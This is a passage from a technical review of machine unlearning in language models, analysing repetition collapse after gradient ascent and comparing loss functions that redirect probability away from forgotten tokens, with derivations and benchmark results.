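Further repeats of a sentence raised the probabilities of its tokens almost steadily until they reached a ceiling. The probabilities rose faster and higher for sentences that were likely from the start, but they also rose for strings of randomly chosen tokens. A collapsed model can therefore keep repeating even a senseless string once it has begun. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to copy whatever followed the same words earlier as a shortcut.

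*FOCUS & RePAIR* (Lee, Park and colleagues, August 2026) separates the risk of entering a loop from the chance of staying in it. The probabilities of staying multiply with each token. If the model continues the loop with a probability of 0.99 at each step, it has a 37 per cent chance of continuing for 100 steps. If the probability is 0.9, the chance is about 1 in 38,000.

Lee and colleagues tested how repetition loops start, using 1,000 texts from an unmodified Llama model. When the model always picked the most likely token, short repeated strings dominated 26.6 per cent of the texts. The researchers went back to the start of each loop, replaced the first two tokens with alternatives from the model's top two candidates, and let the model continue. The rate fell to 10.8 per cent. When the model sampled at random from the likely tokens, the same change reduced the rate from 5.9 to 0.7 per cent.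 Many loops therefore depend on their first one or two tokens. In a separate test with repeated sentences, the probability of the next repeated token rose quickly and then levelled off, as in the 2022 experiments.

Pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller, made loops much more common. Even after fine-tuning to repair the damage, more than 63 per cent of texts were repetitive when the model always chose the most likely token. Repetition after gradient ascent could therefore partly be a general symptom of damaged weights, and does not necessarily show that the unlearning loss promoted a particular token.

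All these measurements come from models that had not undergone unlearning, so the claim that loops contribute to collapse after gradient ascent is an inference. The outputs of unlearned models give some clues, however. Lu and colleagues' typical example of NPO gibberish begins with a fluent statement about civil engineering and then repeats "Moreover. It instilled a sense of discipline." A loop can produce a whole repeated sentence like this, which promoting a single token cannot do.

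Other evidence points to promotion, or at least to damage before any loop starts. In Yin and colleagues' run, the loss on retained text rose even under teacher forcing, where the context contained none of the model's own repeats. *ReLearn* traced an unlearned model's predictions layer by layer for the prompt "Carlos Rivera's mailing address is". The model reached "address" before the 20th layer, but from that layer on its top prediction was "at". If the model had not yet generated any "at", a loop cannot explain this. But "at" is a fairly natural word before an address, so it may have been a close alternative for this prompt rather than a token promoted everywhere.

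For output such as "keen keen keen", both causes probably contribute. Lu and colleagues' score of −1.50 comes from the original model, before any unlearning. If it is an average per token, the original model gave these tokens a typical probability of 0.22, and eight of them would total −12. A first "keen" with a probability of 1 in 160,000, followed by almost certain repeats, would produce the same total. If so, unlearning had to make the first "keen" likely, but the original model would already have continued the repetition.

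The perplexities in *ReLearn* are consistent with this account. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical token probability, so low values mean predictable text. In the paper's top-five analysis, the gradient-ascent model's repetitive answers had a perplexity of 1.86 (a typical token probability of 0.54), compared with 8.60 (0.12) for the original model's answers. The repetitive answers were highly predictable even though the model spread probability over random tokens. Both findings could hold if the probability is spread out at the start of an answer and the model later falls into a loop, but *ReLearn* does not report how the distribution changes as the answer grows.

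Lee and colleagues' replacement test could help show whether promotion or a loop is the main cause of repetition in an unlearned model. An experimenter would replace the first few repeated tokens with sensible ones and let the model continue. The main cause would be promotion if the same token came straight back on many different prompts, or the loop if the model carried on sensibly for a while. It would also help to compare the "always" answer with sampled answers, because Li and colleagues generated it by taking the most likely token at each step, the setting where Lee and colleagues found loops to be most common.

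## In what sense redistribution is the cheapest move

Redistribution happens whether or not the model has lost the fact, so calling it "cheap" must mean only that a model can reach a low unlearning loss without matching a retrained model's distribution or losing the stored information. "Cheap" could refer to the loss value, the change in the output distribution, the change in the weights, or the damage to retained text, and the evidence is different for each.

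### The same loss for every destination

Gu and colleagues point out that a model can make the forget token unlikely either by lowering its logit or by raising the logits of other tokens. Both lower the loss equally, and the same holds for NPO.

Suppose a model gives "Historical" a probability of 0.90, "Romance" 0.06, "Crime" and "Science" 0.02 each, and the unrelated token "Tuesday" one in a million. Each change in the table lowers "Historical" to 0.01, so the gradient-ascent loss is −4.61 every time.

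| Change to the logits | Romance after | Crime, Science after (each) | Tuesday after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower "Historical" by 6.79 | 0.594 | 0.198 | 0.00001 |
| Raise every other token by 6.79 | 0.594 | 0.198 | 0.00001 |
| Raise only "Romance" by 7.30 | 0.990 | 0.0002 | almost 0 |
| Raise only "Tuesday" by 18.3 | 0.0007 | 0.0002 | 0.989 |

The first two rows are identical, so the two routes lead to different distributions only if some competitors' logits rise more than others.

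Gu and colleagues also argue that this freedom encourages the model to predict irrelevant tokens with extreme confidence. The loss alone doesn't imply this, because its value is the same whether the probability moves to relevant or irrelevant tokens. Gradient ascent on free logits would also favour "Romance" over "Tuesday", which needs a much larger logit rise. The irrelevant tokens in their experiments therefore need another explanation, such as shared weights.

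Redistribution scores well by this measure, but so does any other outcome with the same forget probability, including one that exactly matches a retrained model's preferences among the competitors.

### The smallest change in the output distribution

A natural way to measure the change at one position is the KL divergence from the new distribution $q$ to the old one $p$, which is $\sum_v q_v \log(q_v/p_v)$. If unlearning must bring the forget token's probability from $p_y$ down to $\epsilon$, the divergence splits into three terms:

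$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \epsilon \log\frac{\epsilon}{p_y} + (1-\epsilon)\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{1-p_y} + (1-\epsilon)\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde q \,\|\, \tilde p)$$

Here $\tilde p$ and $\tilde q$ are the old and new distributions over the competitors alone, rescaled to sum to one. The target $\epsilon$ fixes the first two terms. The third is never negative, and it is zero only if the competitors keep their relative probabilities. The smallest possible change therefore multiplies every competitor's probability by the same factor:

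$$q_v = p_v\,\frac{1-\epsilon}{1-p_y}$$

Lowering only the forget token's logit shares the probability it loses among its competitors in proportion to their old probabilities. For a given drop in the forget token's probability, this minimizes the KL divergence between the old and new distributions, whichever direction it is measured in. Bringing the token from 0.9 down to 0.01 multiplies every competitor's probability by 9.9, and the KL divergence is about 2.22 nats from new to old and 3.82 nats from old to new.

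Gradient ascent takes a different path because it raises likely competitors' logits more. The table compares the two outcomes for very small gradient steps and leaves out "Tuesday". The last column is an invented example of what a retrained model might predict if it knew about genres in general but not about Carmen Montenegro.

| | Before | Smallest KL change | Gradient ascent | Possible retrained model |
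|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Romance | 0.06 | 0.594 | 0.954 | 0.35 |
| Crime | 0.02 | 0.198 | 0.018 | 0.30 |
| Science | 0.02 | 0.198 | 0.018 | 0.25 |
| KL from new to old (nats) | 0 | 2.22 | 2.59 | 1.84 |
| Gradient-ascent loss | −0.11 | −4.61 | −4.61 | −2.30 |

Gradient ascent produces about 16 per cent more KL divergence than necessary here. Most of the excess builds up late. When the probability of "Historical" has fallen to 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.54 nats, against a minimum of 0.51. A plain gradient step on free logits is the most efficient step for its length, but that length is the straight-line distance between two sets of logits, not KL divergence, so gradient ascent does not minimise the KL change in the output distribution.

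Collapse onto an unrelated token produces a much larger KL divergence than redistribution does. If all the probability ends up on one token, the KL divergence from the new distribution to the old one is minus the logarithm of that token's original probability, which is 2.8 nats for "Romance" and 13.8 nats for "Tuesday". A tendency to change the predictions as little as possible therefore can't explain why a model repeats an irrelevant word.

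The retrained column is the closest to the original model because the probability of "Historical" falls less. Different invented numbers could reverse the order, but the example shows that matching a retrained model doesn't always change the outputs more than suppression does. But the gradient-ascent loss is lower at a probability of 0.01 than at 0.10, so training would push the probability below the retrained model's.

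Zhai and colleagues' results on the 5 per cent TOFU split show that an unlearned model can still predict about as many forget tokens as the retrained model while producing much worse text. Exact memorization is the share of the true answer's tokens that a model ranks first under teacher forcing. In Llama-2-7B, it was 0.67 after retraining, 0.64 after gradient difference and 0.66 after NPO, but the fluency scores were 0.89, 0.23 and 0.81 respectively. Forget quality was 0.04 for gradient difference and 0.63 for NPO.

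### Few layers and small weight changes

Zhai and colleagues define the cost of unlearning as the size of the change to the model's parameters, but they argue for their own method by counting how many text positions and logits receive a gradient. A gradient from a few logits can still change weights throughout the network, so this count does not measure the size of the parameter change.

Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026) come closer in *Forgetting Only What Matters*. In unlearning experiments on TOFU, they kept the objective fixed and varied which layers of Llama-3.2-1B could change. They ranked layers by the ratio of the forget loss's gradient size to the retain loss's, and also tried four early layers as a deliberately poor choice.

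| Layers edited | Forget score | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.80 | 2.90 |
| One late layer | 2.35 | 2.85 |
| Two late layers | 1.90 | 2.89 |
| Four middle-to-late layers | 1.42 | 2.91 |
| Twelve layers from all depths | 1.28 | 2.80 |
| Four early layers | 4.80 | 2.05 |

Both columns are ROUGE scores on a scale from 0 to 10. The forget score measures how much of the true text's wording the model reproduces when it continues a passage from the forget set, and the utility score measures the same overlap for answers to retained questions. Editing two late layers cut the forget score by about two thirds and barely lowered utility. Editing four early layers cut the forget score by about a sixth and lowered utility by almost 30 per cent.

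These scores show that the model's wording is easy to change through its late layers. They don't show whether the model lost the information or where the probability went. Guo and colleagues got weaker results from training only the last two layers, which fits this reading because they tested whether the model could still pick the right answer from a list. Hong and colleagues' restorations, in which the late layers passed on most of the effect of unlearning, also fit.

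The objective also added two terms to gradient ascent: a retain term and a term that pushes predictions on forget prompts away from the original model's. In a separate test, however, the forget term alone, applied to selected layers, gave a forget score of 1.56 and a utility of 2.83, compared with 1.24 and 2.90 for the full method. The extra terms therefore do not explain most of the effect.

The contrast between late and early layers is large, but it needs replication. The late layers differed from the early ones in gradient ratio as well as position, and no run tested late layers with low ratios. Ranjan and colleagues also report identical scores and standard deviations for the original model on TOFU, KnowUnDo and both parts of MUSE, which is implausible for such different texts.

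*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) measured how far unlearning moves the weights, using the straight-line distance between the original and unlearned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, averaged over the three TOFU splits. The methods included RMU, which pushes hidden states on forget text towards a random direction, and a pruning method, which sets weights to zero if they matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

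| Method | Distance from the original weights | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.875 | 0.199 |
| Gradient difference | 0.569 | 0.498 |
| NPO | 0.748 | 0.487 |
| RMU | 0.769 | 0.561 |
| Pruning (milder version) | 81.4 | 0.494 |
| Retraining | not reported | 0.596 |

Spread evenly over the model's 1.2 billion weights, a distance of 0.875 is a change of about 0.000025 per weight. Gradient ascent therefore changes the weights very little, but RMU moved them about as little, although it targets hidden states instead of token probabilities. The short distance probably comes from brief fine-tuning at a low learning rate, whatever the loss. Pruning necessarily moves the weights further because it sets some of them to zero.

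A large change in the weights is not evidence that knowledge was removed, either. When Chen and colleagues added random noise to Qwen2.5-14B, the weights moved by 404, almost as far as under their pruning method (443), but accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions fell only from 0.583 to 0.562.

The distance for the retrained model, which is missing, matters most. On TOFU it could also be small, because the original and retrained models are both fine-tuned from the same base model, on data that overlap by 90 to 99 per cent. *Deep Unlearn* (2024) measured distances to retrained models for image classifiers. The unlearned models were about equally far from the retrained one despite large differences in performance, and the best method's models were usually no closer to it than the original model was. The methods were also hard to compare because they used different amounts of weight decay,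 which shrinks weights during training. Weight distance therefore might not distinguish redistribution from removal, even if the missing distance were known.

### What the retain term leaves free

The retain term is the only part of the gradient-difference loss that opposes a change to the model. For a small weight change $\Delta\theta$, it rises by approximately

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} \approx g_{\text{retain}} \cdot \Delta\theta$$

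where $g_{\text{retain}}$ is its gradient. The original model has already trained on the retain set, so this gradient starts out small. Beyond that, a change costs something only to the extent that it alters predictions on retained text.

Redistribution can require changing only one row of the output head. Suppose the hidden state after the question about Carmen Montenegro has a component along some direction, and no retained hidden state does. Subtracting a suitable multiple of that direction from the row for "Historical" lowers its logit by 6.79 at the forget position and changes no other logit there or on the retained data, so the retain loss stays the same. The earlier layers still compute what they did before, including whatever they store about Montenegro. The edit also produces the smallest KL change, because it lowers only the forget token's logit.

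Such an edit leaves the fact in place. It doesn't change the loss on retained text because it acts only on forget prompts. If some weights were active only for Montenegro, erasing what they store wouldn't change that loss either. Chen and colleagues use this reasoning to choose which weights to prune. In a linear layer, a weight's gradient is proportional to its input activation. If that input is inactive on retained text, training on the text will neither oppose a change to the weight nor reverse it.

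Their results suggest that a much larger edit doesn't necessarily do more damage. In the 1-billion-parameter model, pruning moved the weights about a hundred times as far as NPO but left slightly higher utility (0.494 against 0.487). In the 3-billion-parameter model, however, NPO kept utility at 0.663, while the mildest pruning lowered it to 0.555. The retain term therefore favours changes that have little effect on retained text, and these aren't consistently the smallest edits or the ones that redistribute probability. Such changes are harder to find when the forget and retain sets share words and facts.

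An unlearning run may damage a model's general abilities even with a retain term. In Gu and colleagues' experiments on hazardous biology, the original Zephyr-7B-beta answered 1,591 world-knowledge questions correctly and followed 99 per cent of instructions. After gradient difference or NPO, it answered 53 correctly and followed none. After RMU, it answered 1,597 and followed 98 per cent. RMU took 4 minutes to run, against 25 for SimNPO, the NPO variant they timed. Pushing down token probabilities was therefore neither the least damaging nor the fastest way to suppress knowledge in these tests.

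Some of that damage may be easy to repair. Chen and colleagues raised the utility of their gradient-ascent model from 0.20 to 0.60 with one epoch of training on retained text, though the training also brought back some of the forgotten answers.

### The missing price of removal

Testing whether redistribution takes fewer training steps, changes the weights less or loses less utility than removal requires measuring both in the same model. No published experiment seems to have done this. Yoon and colleagues allow distance from retraining to be measured between weights or between behaviours, and the result could depend on that choice.

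The closest measurements come from Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text, with Korean as the material to forget, and a comparison model on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to match the comparison model's next-token distributions on both languages. The difference fell almost to zero, so fine-tuning could put the probability where a retrained model would. But the fine-tuned model relearned Korean much faster than the comparison model did, so fine-tuning had not removed its knowledge of Korean.

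Lee and colleagues tried to get closer to removal by shrinking an unlearned model's weights and adding random noise to them, then training the model to reproduce its outputs from before the damage. More damage made the forgotten ability harder to restore, but the model then needed more training to repair. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on filtered data, and took 60 to 80 per cent as much compute to produce. They say this kind of training takes considerably more compute than unlearning by fine-tuning.

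This supports the view that removal takes more work than redistribution, but only indirectly. The unlearned model was produced using a loss that flattens the distribution, not gradient ascent, and resistance to relearning is a stand-in for removal. Korean also made up half of the training data, so removing a single author might take far less work. Other methods might also take less work than the one tested.

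TOFU would allow a direct comparison, because its retrained models take little compute to produce. Starting from one fine-tuned model, an experimenter could run gradient ascent until the forget tokens are as unlikely as in the retrained model. A second run, from the same starting point, would train a copy to match the retrained model's full distribution. A third would continue until the model also resists relearning as well as the retrained one does. Comparing the runs' steps, weight distance and utility would show how much of the extra training, weight change and utility loss comes from choosing the right competitors and how much from removing what the model has stored.

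## Objectives that choose where the probability goes

Gradient ascent and NPO specify only which token should lose probability. Several newer losses also specify which tokens should gain it. To compare them, suppose a vocabulary has four tokens, and the model gives "Historical" (the forget token) 0.70, "Romance" 0.15, "Crime" 0.10 and "Science" 0.05. The table shows each method's target distribution.

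| Method | Rule | Historical | Romance | Crime | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Inverted hinge loss | Everything to the runner-up | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CE-U | Proportional shares | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Source-code method | Proportional shares, leading competitors only | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Unilogit | Forget token at one over the vocabulary size, the rest in proportion | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
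| Prefix-aware unlearning | Equal logits for the top candidates (here three) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| MASC | A limit on the forget token's lead over its nearest rivals (here two) | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Replacement text | Everything to a chosen word (here "Science") | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

### The runner-up

Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, wanted a loss that could not fall forever and that would not raise thousands of irrelevant tokens. Their inverted hinge loss for one position is

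$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IHL}} = 1 + p_y - \max_{v \neq y} p_v$$

The loss falls when the forget token $y$ loses probability or its strongest competitor $s$ gains some. Differentiating it gives the step for each logit:

$$z_y \leftarrow z_y - \eta\,p_y(1 - p_y + p_s), \qquad z_s \leftarrow z_s + \eta\,p_s(1 + p_y - p_s)$$

$$z_v \leftarrow z_v + \eta\,p_v(p_y - p_s) \quad \text{for every other } v$$

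With $\eta = 1$, the logit of "Romance" rises by 0.23 in the first step, compared with 0.15 under gradient ascent. The logit of "Crime" rises by about 0.06 instead of 0.10. Once "Romance" overtakes "Historical", the logits of "Crime" and "Science" start to fall.

The loss reaches its minimum of zero only when the runner-up has all the probability. This limit prevents the endless drift of gradient ascent, but the minimum is also an extreme case of the squeezing effect. The runner-up's logit keeps rising even after the forget token has no probability left. If "Historical" is at zero and "Romance" at 0.6, each step still raises the logit of "Romance" by 0.24. The runner-up usually fits the sentence, so this objective favours fluent text, but a retrained model would rarely give the runner-up all the probability.

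Cha and colleagues trained only LoRA adapters, which they initialized from weights that mattered more for the forget set than for retained text. They unlearned 32 memorized sequences from GPT-Neo-125M, a small open model. With gradient difference and ordinary LoRA, the model did not forget enough in 20 epochs, and forcing it to forget more damaged its other abilities. Cha and colleagues' loss and initialization together performed about as well as gradient difference with full fine-tuning. Because both changed at once, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

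### All competitors in proportion

Yang (2025), in *CE-U*, sets the forget token's logit to minus infinity and applies softmax again. This gives each competitor the target $q_v = p_v/(1-p_y)$, which is proportional sharing. The model then trains towards that target with ordinary cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE-U}} = -\sum_{v \neq y} q_v \log p_v$$

Training treats the target as a constant within each step but recomputes it from the current model at the next. The gradient gives

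$$z_y \leftarrow z_y - \eta\,p_y, \qquad z_v \leftarrow z_v + \eta\,\frac{p_y}{1-p_y}\,p_v$$

This is the gradient-ascent step with every logit's update multiplied by the same factor, $p_y/(1-p_y)$. CE-U therefore changes the size of the update at each position, but not which competitors gain there. The update is large when the model is confident and shrinks as the forget token becomes unlikely, as Yang intended. But the competitors do not keep their original ratios. On free logits with very small steps, "Romance" reaches a probability of 0.82 when "Historical" has fallen to 0.01, while proportional sharing would give it about 0.50. Each new target uses the current ratios, which previous steps have already distorted.

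On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, CE-U reached a forget quality of 0.16 when forgetting 1 per cent of the authors, but only 0.002 at 5 per cent and 0.00000001 at 10 per cent, far below the 0.05 threshold. The method uses no retain data, and utility stayed between 0.55 and 0.61. Its bounded, fading gradient doesn't rule out repetition. One unlearned model invented plausible book titles for a forgotten author but answered a question about the author's birthplace with "Honorable member" over and over.

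Jiang and colleagues' method for unlearning source code, PROD, computes the target once from the original model and keeps it fixed. After removing the forget token, it keeps the smallest set of competitors that holds at least 80 per cent of the remaining probability, and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. In the example, "Romance" and "Crime" together hold 83 per cent, so the target excludes "Science".

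With a fixed target $q$, each logit changes by $\eta(q_v - p_v)$, so if the probability of "Romance" rises above its target, the next step lowers its logit. Jiang and colleagues report that when they updated the target as the model changed, the model's output tended to collapse to the most frequent token. The CE-U gradient partly explains this, because a moving target does not restore the original ratios. The leading competitor at each position should therefore come to dominate, and shared weights could then favour a token that leads at many positions.

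PROD was tested on CodeLlama-7B by giving the model the first half of a copyrighted file and comparing its continuation with the real second half. General coding ability was also measured. Of the five methods, PROD gave the best balance between forgetting the copyrighted code and keeping general coding ability. It also gave the best balance for insecure code and outdated library functions. Of the cutoffs tested, keeping the whole tail gave the worst results. Setting the forget token's target below zero, which brings back a gradient-ascent push, made the model collapse.

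Vasilev, Herold and colleagues (2025), in *Unilogit*, leave the forget token a little probability. They replace its logit with

$$\tilde z_y = \log \frac{\sum_{v \neq y} e^{z_v}}{|V| - 1}$$

where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. After softmax, the forget token has probability $1/|V|$ and the competitors share the rest in proportion. The loss is the KL divergence from the model's distribution to this target, plus a retain term where retain data are available.

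Unlike Jiang and colleagues, they rebuild the target from the current model on purpose. They argue that unlearning should bring the model closer to the retrained one, so that its latest predictions make a better guide than the original ones. But since the target always has the model's own competitor ratios, the loss at each position depends only on $p_y$. Its gradient is again the gradient-ascent gradient, this time multiplied by

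$$p_y \log \frac{p_y(|V| - 1)}{1 - p_y}$$

The factor is zero when $p_y = 1/|V|$ and negative below that, so Unilogit adds a stopping point to gradient ascent. In the four-token example, it stops with "Romance" at a probability of 0.45 instead of the intended 0.38. With Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the stopping point would be 0.000008, and "Romance" would be above 0.99 by then.

On MUSE News, Unilogit gave a better trade-off between forgetting and retention than NPO and several other methods. It also outperformed the other methods on RWKU, a benchmark for forgetting famous people, where Vasilev and colleagues used no retain data. Plain gradient ascent did almost as well as Unilogit on RWKU, as we would expect from their shared gradient direction.

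A model that knew nothing about the language or the fact would give each token a probability of $1/|V|$. This is far lower than the probability that a retrained model, which still knows the language, would give a common genre such as "Historical".

### A flat set of candidates

Zhai and colleagues want to prevent any single competitor from taking over. Their prefix-aware method, PALU, takes the $K$ most likely tokens under the original model, forget token included, and pulls their logits towards a common value $c$:

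$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{v \in \text{top } K} (z_v - c)^2$$

They apply it only to the first three tokens of each sensitive phrase, and use a language model to identify these phrases. They apply no loss to the rest of the phrase, reasoning that changing the opening already diverts the answer. On ordinary words, a KL penalty keeps the model close to its original predictions. Sensitive words make up only 26 to 28 per cent of the answers in TOFU's forget sets, so most of the answer text isn't targeted for unlearning.

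In the example, this loss makes "Historical", "Romance" and "Crime" equally likely if $c$ is the average of the four original logits. With a real vocabulary, Zhai and colleagues found that $K = 5{,}000$ worked best, with $c$ set to the average of all the model's current logits. Most tokens in the vocabulary make no sense in the context, so that average is low. If training drove the loss to zero, tokens ranked just below the top 5,000 would become the most likely, because the loss does not lower them. Training evidently stops well short of this, since the unlearned Llama-2-7B kept a fluency score of 0.81, the same as after NPO.

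| TOFU, 5 per cent split | Forget quality, Llama-2-7B | Utility, Llama-2-7B | Forget quality, Llama-3.1-8B | Utility, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Prefix-aware unlearning | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Retrained model | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

Forget quality depended on the position of the unlearned tokens. In Llama-2-7B, unlearning three random tokens instead of the first three lowered it from 0.71 to 0.11.

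With $K = 1$, utility fell to about 0.0001. The forget loss may have overwhelmed the terms that protect other text, because the factor $1/K$ makes the gradient on the forget token's logit 5,000 times larger at $K = 1$ than at $K = 5{,}000$ for the same logits. Zhai and colleagues instead take the result as evidence that probability moves to synonyms when a loss lowers only one token, but a synonym in the forgotten answer would not ruin answers about other subjects.

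### A smaller lead

Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, stop pushing once the forget token no longer dominates. Their method, MASC, compares its logit with those of its $k$ strongest competitors, the set $S_k$:

$$m = \beta z_y - \log \sum_{v \in S_k} e^{\beta z_v}$$

A larger $\beta$ makes this margin depend more on the single strongest rival. With $\beta = 1$, $m$ is below $\log(\rho/(1-\rho))$ exactly when the forget token has less than a fraction $\rho$ of the total probability of itself and its $k$ rivals. The loss is a hinge that is zero once the margin is below the threshold by the safety allowance, and grows linearly with the margin above that point. The table's MASC row uses $k = 2$ and $\rho = 0.25$, without the safety allowance.

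While the hinge is active and $\beta = 1$, the forget token's logit falls by a fixed amount per step. The competing tokens' logits rise by the same total, divided in proportion to their probabilities. "Romance" therefore still gains probability relative to "Crime", as under gradient ascent, but the hinge becomes inactive before "Romance" can take all the probability. Training ends when the share of forget tokens above the threshold, measured on 8 to 16 forget examples, falls below a chosen tolerance.

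The threshold also limits verbatim copying. If at least 18 tokens of a 20-token answer meet it with $\rho = 0.25$, the probability of the whole answer is at most $0.25^{18}$, or about 1 in 69 billion. The bound does not cover paraphrases, as Di Gennaro and colleagues acknowledge, so a paraphrase such as "She mainly writes in English" could remain likely.

On the 10 per cent TOFU split, MASC took 88 seconds with Llama-2-7B, compared with 856 seconds for NPO. The unlearned model's answers overlapped with the true answers about as little as the retrained model's did, though the overlap varied considerably between runs. The true answers still had a length-adjusted probability of 0.33, compared with 0.15 after retraining, so MASC suppressed them less than retraining did.

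MASC's results on MUSE were mixed. On the Harry Potter books, it scored 31 on forgotten knowledge and 65 on retained knowledge, close to the retrained model's 30 and 69. On BBC news, retained knowledge fell to 23, compared with 55 for the retrained model. Di Gennaro and colleagues describe retain utility on the news task as "sometimes slightly lower", which understates the loss. A threshold that suits one forget set can evidently be too strict for another, and calibrating it requires knowing a retrained model's margins.

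### Replacement text

Training on a different answer specifies which token should gain probability. Ordinary training towards "Science" would raise its logit by $\eta(1 - 0.05)$ and lower each other token's logit by $\eta$ times that token's probability. The logit of "Historical" would therefore fall most and that of "Romance" next, whereas gradient ascent raises the logits of likely competitors.

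*ReLearn* trains the model on replacement answers and never directly lowers the probability of the original answer. DeepSeek-V3 rewrites each forget question by changing its wording, adding context, adding noise, or changing its logical form. It then writes a relevant but deliberately vague answer and checks that the answer reveals nothing sensitive. For a question about contacting an invented person, one such answer is that she can be reached through "conventional electronic communication channels". The training data also include general questions and sentence-completion versions of these answers. The loss combines the standard language-modeling loss on all of this data and the retain set with a KL penalty for drifting from the original model on retained text.

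On the 10 per cent TOFU split, *ReLearn* gave Llama-2-7B-chat a forgetting rate of 81 per cent on the targeted answers and a retention rate of 98 per cent on the others. NPO with a retain term reached 100 per cent forgetting but only 54 per cent retention. GPT-4o rated the fluency of the answers to forget questions at 4.8 out of 5 for *ReLearn* and 1.3 for NPO. The forgetting rate counts an answer as forgotten if it contains few of the key names and facts or contradicts the original. It therefore measures only the model's output, and training a model to answer vaguely can raise it even if the facts are still stored. For KnowUnDo, preparing the data for *ReLearn* used over a million input tokens, and preparation and training together took four hours.

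Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, keep gradient ascent and combine it with training on harmless text. Each forget example comes with $K - 1$ normal examples, and a smoothing rate $r$ sets their weights:

$$\text{forget: } -\left(1 - \frac{K-1}{K}\,r\right), \qquad \text{each normal example: } -\frac{r}{K}$$

The model unlearns examples with negative weights and learns those with positive weights. At $r = 0$, the formula gives plain gradient ascent. With $K = 5$ and $r = -4$, the forget example has a weight of −4.2 and each normal example has a weight of 0.8. Under this formula, the model learns the normal text only when $r$ is negative, and unlearns it along with the forget example when $r$ is between 0 and 1. The paper's overall objective seems to give the normal text the opposite sign, so it is unclear which rule the experiments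 followed.

For TOFU, the normal examples were mostly question-answer pairs from the retain set that resembled the forget example, with "I don't know" as a fallback. If the retained pairs kept their own questions, they train the model on answers about other authors and provide no target for the forget question. The method then amounts to gradient difference with carefully chosen retain examples.

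On the 1 per cent split, the best smoothing rate raised forget quality from 0.05 to 0.40 in OPT-2.7B and from 0.05 to 0.10 in Phi-1.5B. In Llama-2-7B, the largest of the three models, forget quality stayed at 0.007, the same as for gradient ascent. Pang and colleagues describe their method as the best on all three models, but in Llama-2-7B it only ties with several baselines, all below the 0.05 threshold.

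### Pushing down the likely alternatives as well

Li and colleagues found that NPO leaves probability on likely paraphrases, so they added those paraphrases to the unlearning targets. They call the model's confident predictions its beliefs, and they call the method bootstrapping because these added targets come from the model itself. BS-T applies the method to single tokens, and BS-S applies it to whole responses.

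BS-T takes the $k$ most likely tokens at a position and rescales their probabilities to sum to one, which gives a distribution $q$. It then mixes $q$ with the forget token, using a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$t_v = \lambda\,q_v + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{1}[v = y], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{BS-T}} = \sum_v t_v \log p_v$$

Training minimizes this loss and treats $t$ as a constant within each step. Since $t$ sums to one, the derivative with respect to $z_v$ is $t_v - p_v$, and the step is

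$$z_v \leftarrow z_v + \eta\,(p_v - t_v)$$

At $\lambda = 0$, BS-T is gradient ascent. Li and colleagues give the gradient as $p_v - t_v$, which would raise the forget token's probability under gradient descent. They also write that BS-T adds $\lambda q_v$ to each competitor's gradient under gradient ascent, which is correct once the signs are reversed.

Let $M$ be the total probability of the top $k$ tokens. For a competitor among them, $q_v = p_v/M$, so its logit changes by

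$$\eta\,p_v\left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{M}\right)$$

BS-T lowers a likely competitor's logit only if the top $k$ tokens together hold less than $\lambda$ of the probability. Otherwise the logit still rises, but by less than under gradient ascent. The next table shows one step for the genre example with $\eta = 1$, $k = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Token | Probability | Logit change, gradient ascent | Logit change, BS-T |
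|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | 0.70 | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| Romance | 0.15 | +0.15 | +0.06 |
| Crime | 0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Science | 0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

"Crime" now rises more than "Romance" because it falls just outside the top two. If $k$ is large enough for the top tokens to hold nearly all the probability, $M$ is close to one, the difference disappears, and the whole step becomes the gradient-ascent step multiplied by $1-\lambda$. BS-T therefore needs a small $k$, a flat distribution or another change to $q$ to redirect much probability. Li and colleagues allow a temperature that smooths $q$. This gives the runner-up a larger share of $q$ when the forget token dominates, and can make the runner-up's probability fall instead of rise.

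BS-S samples confident responses to each forget prompt and adds them to the forget set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BS-S}} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}(\text{forget responses}) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(\text{sampled responses})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ can be any unlearning loss. Applying it to samples extends unlearning beyond the original wording, which token-level methods don't do because they rely on teacher forcing. If "She mainly writes in English" is one of the samples, the loss lowers the probability of "English" after "She mainly writes in" as well as after the original wording.

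How the samples are drawn matters. For any model, the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the model's own samples:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = 0$$

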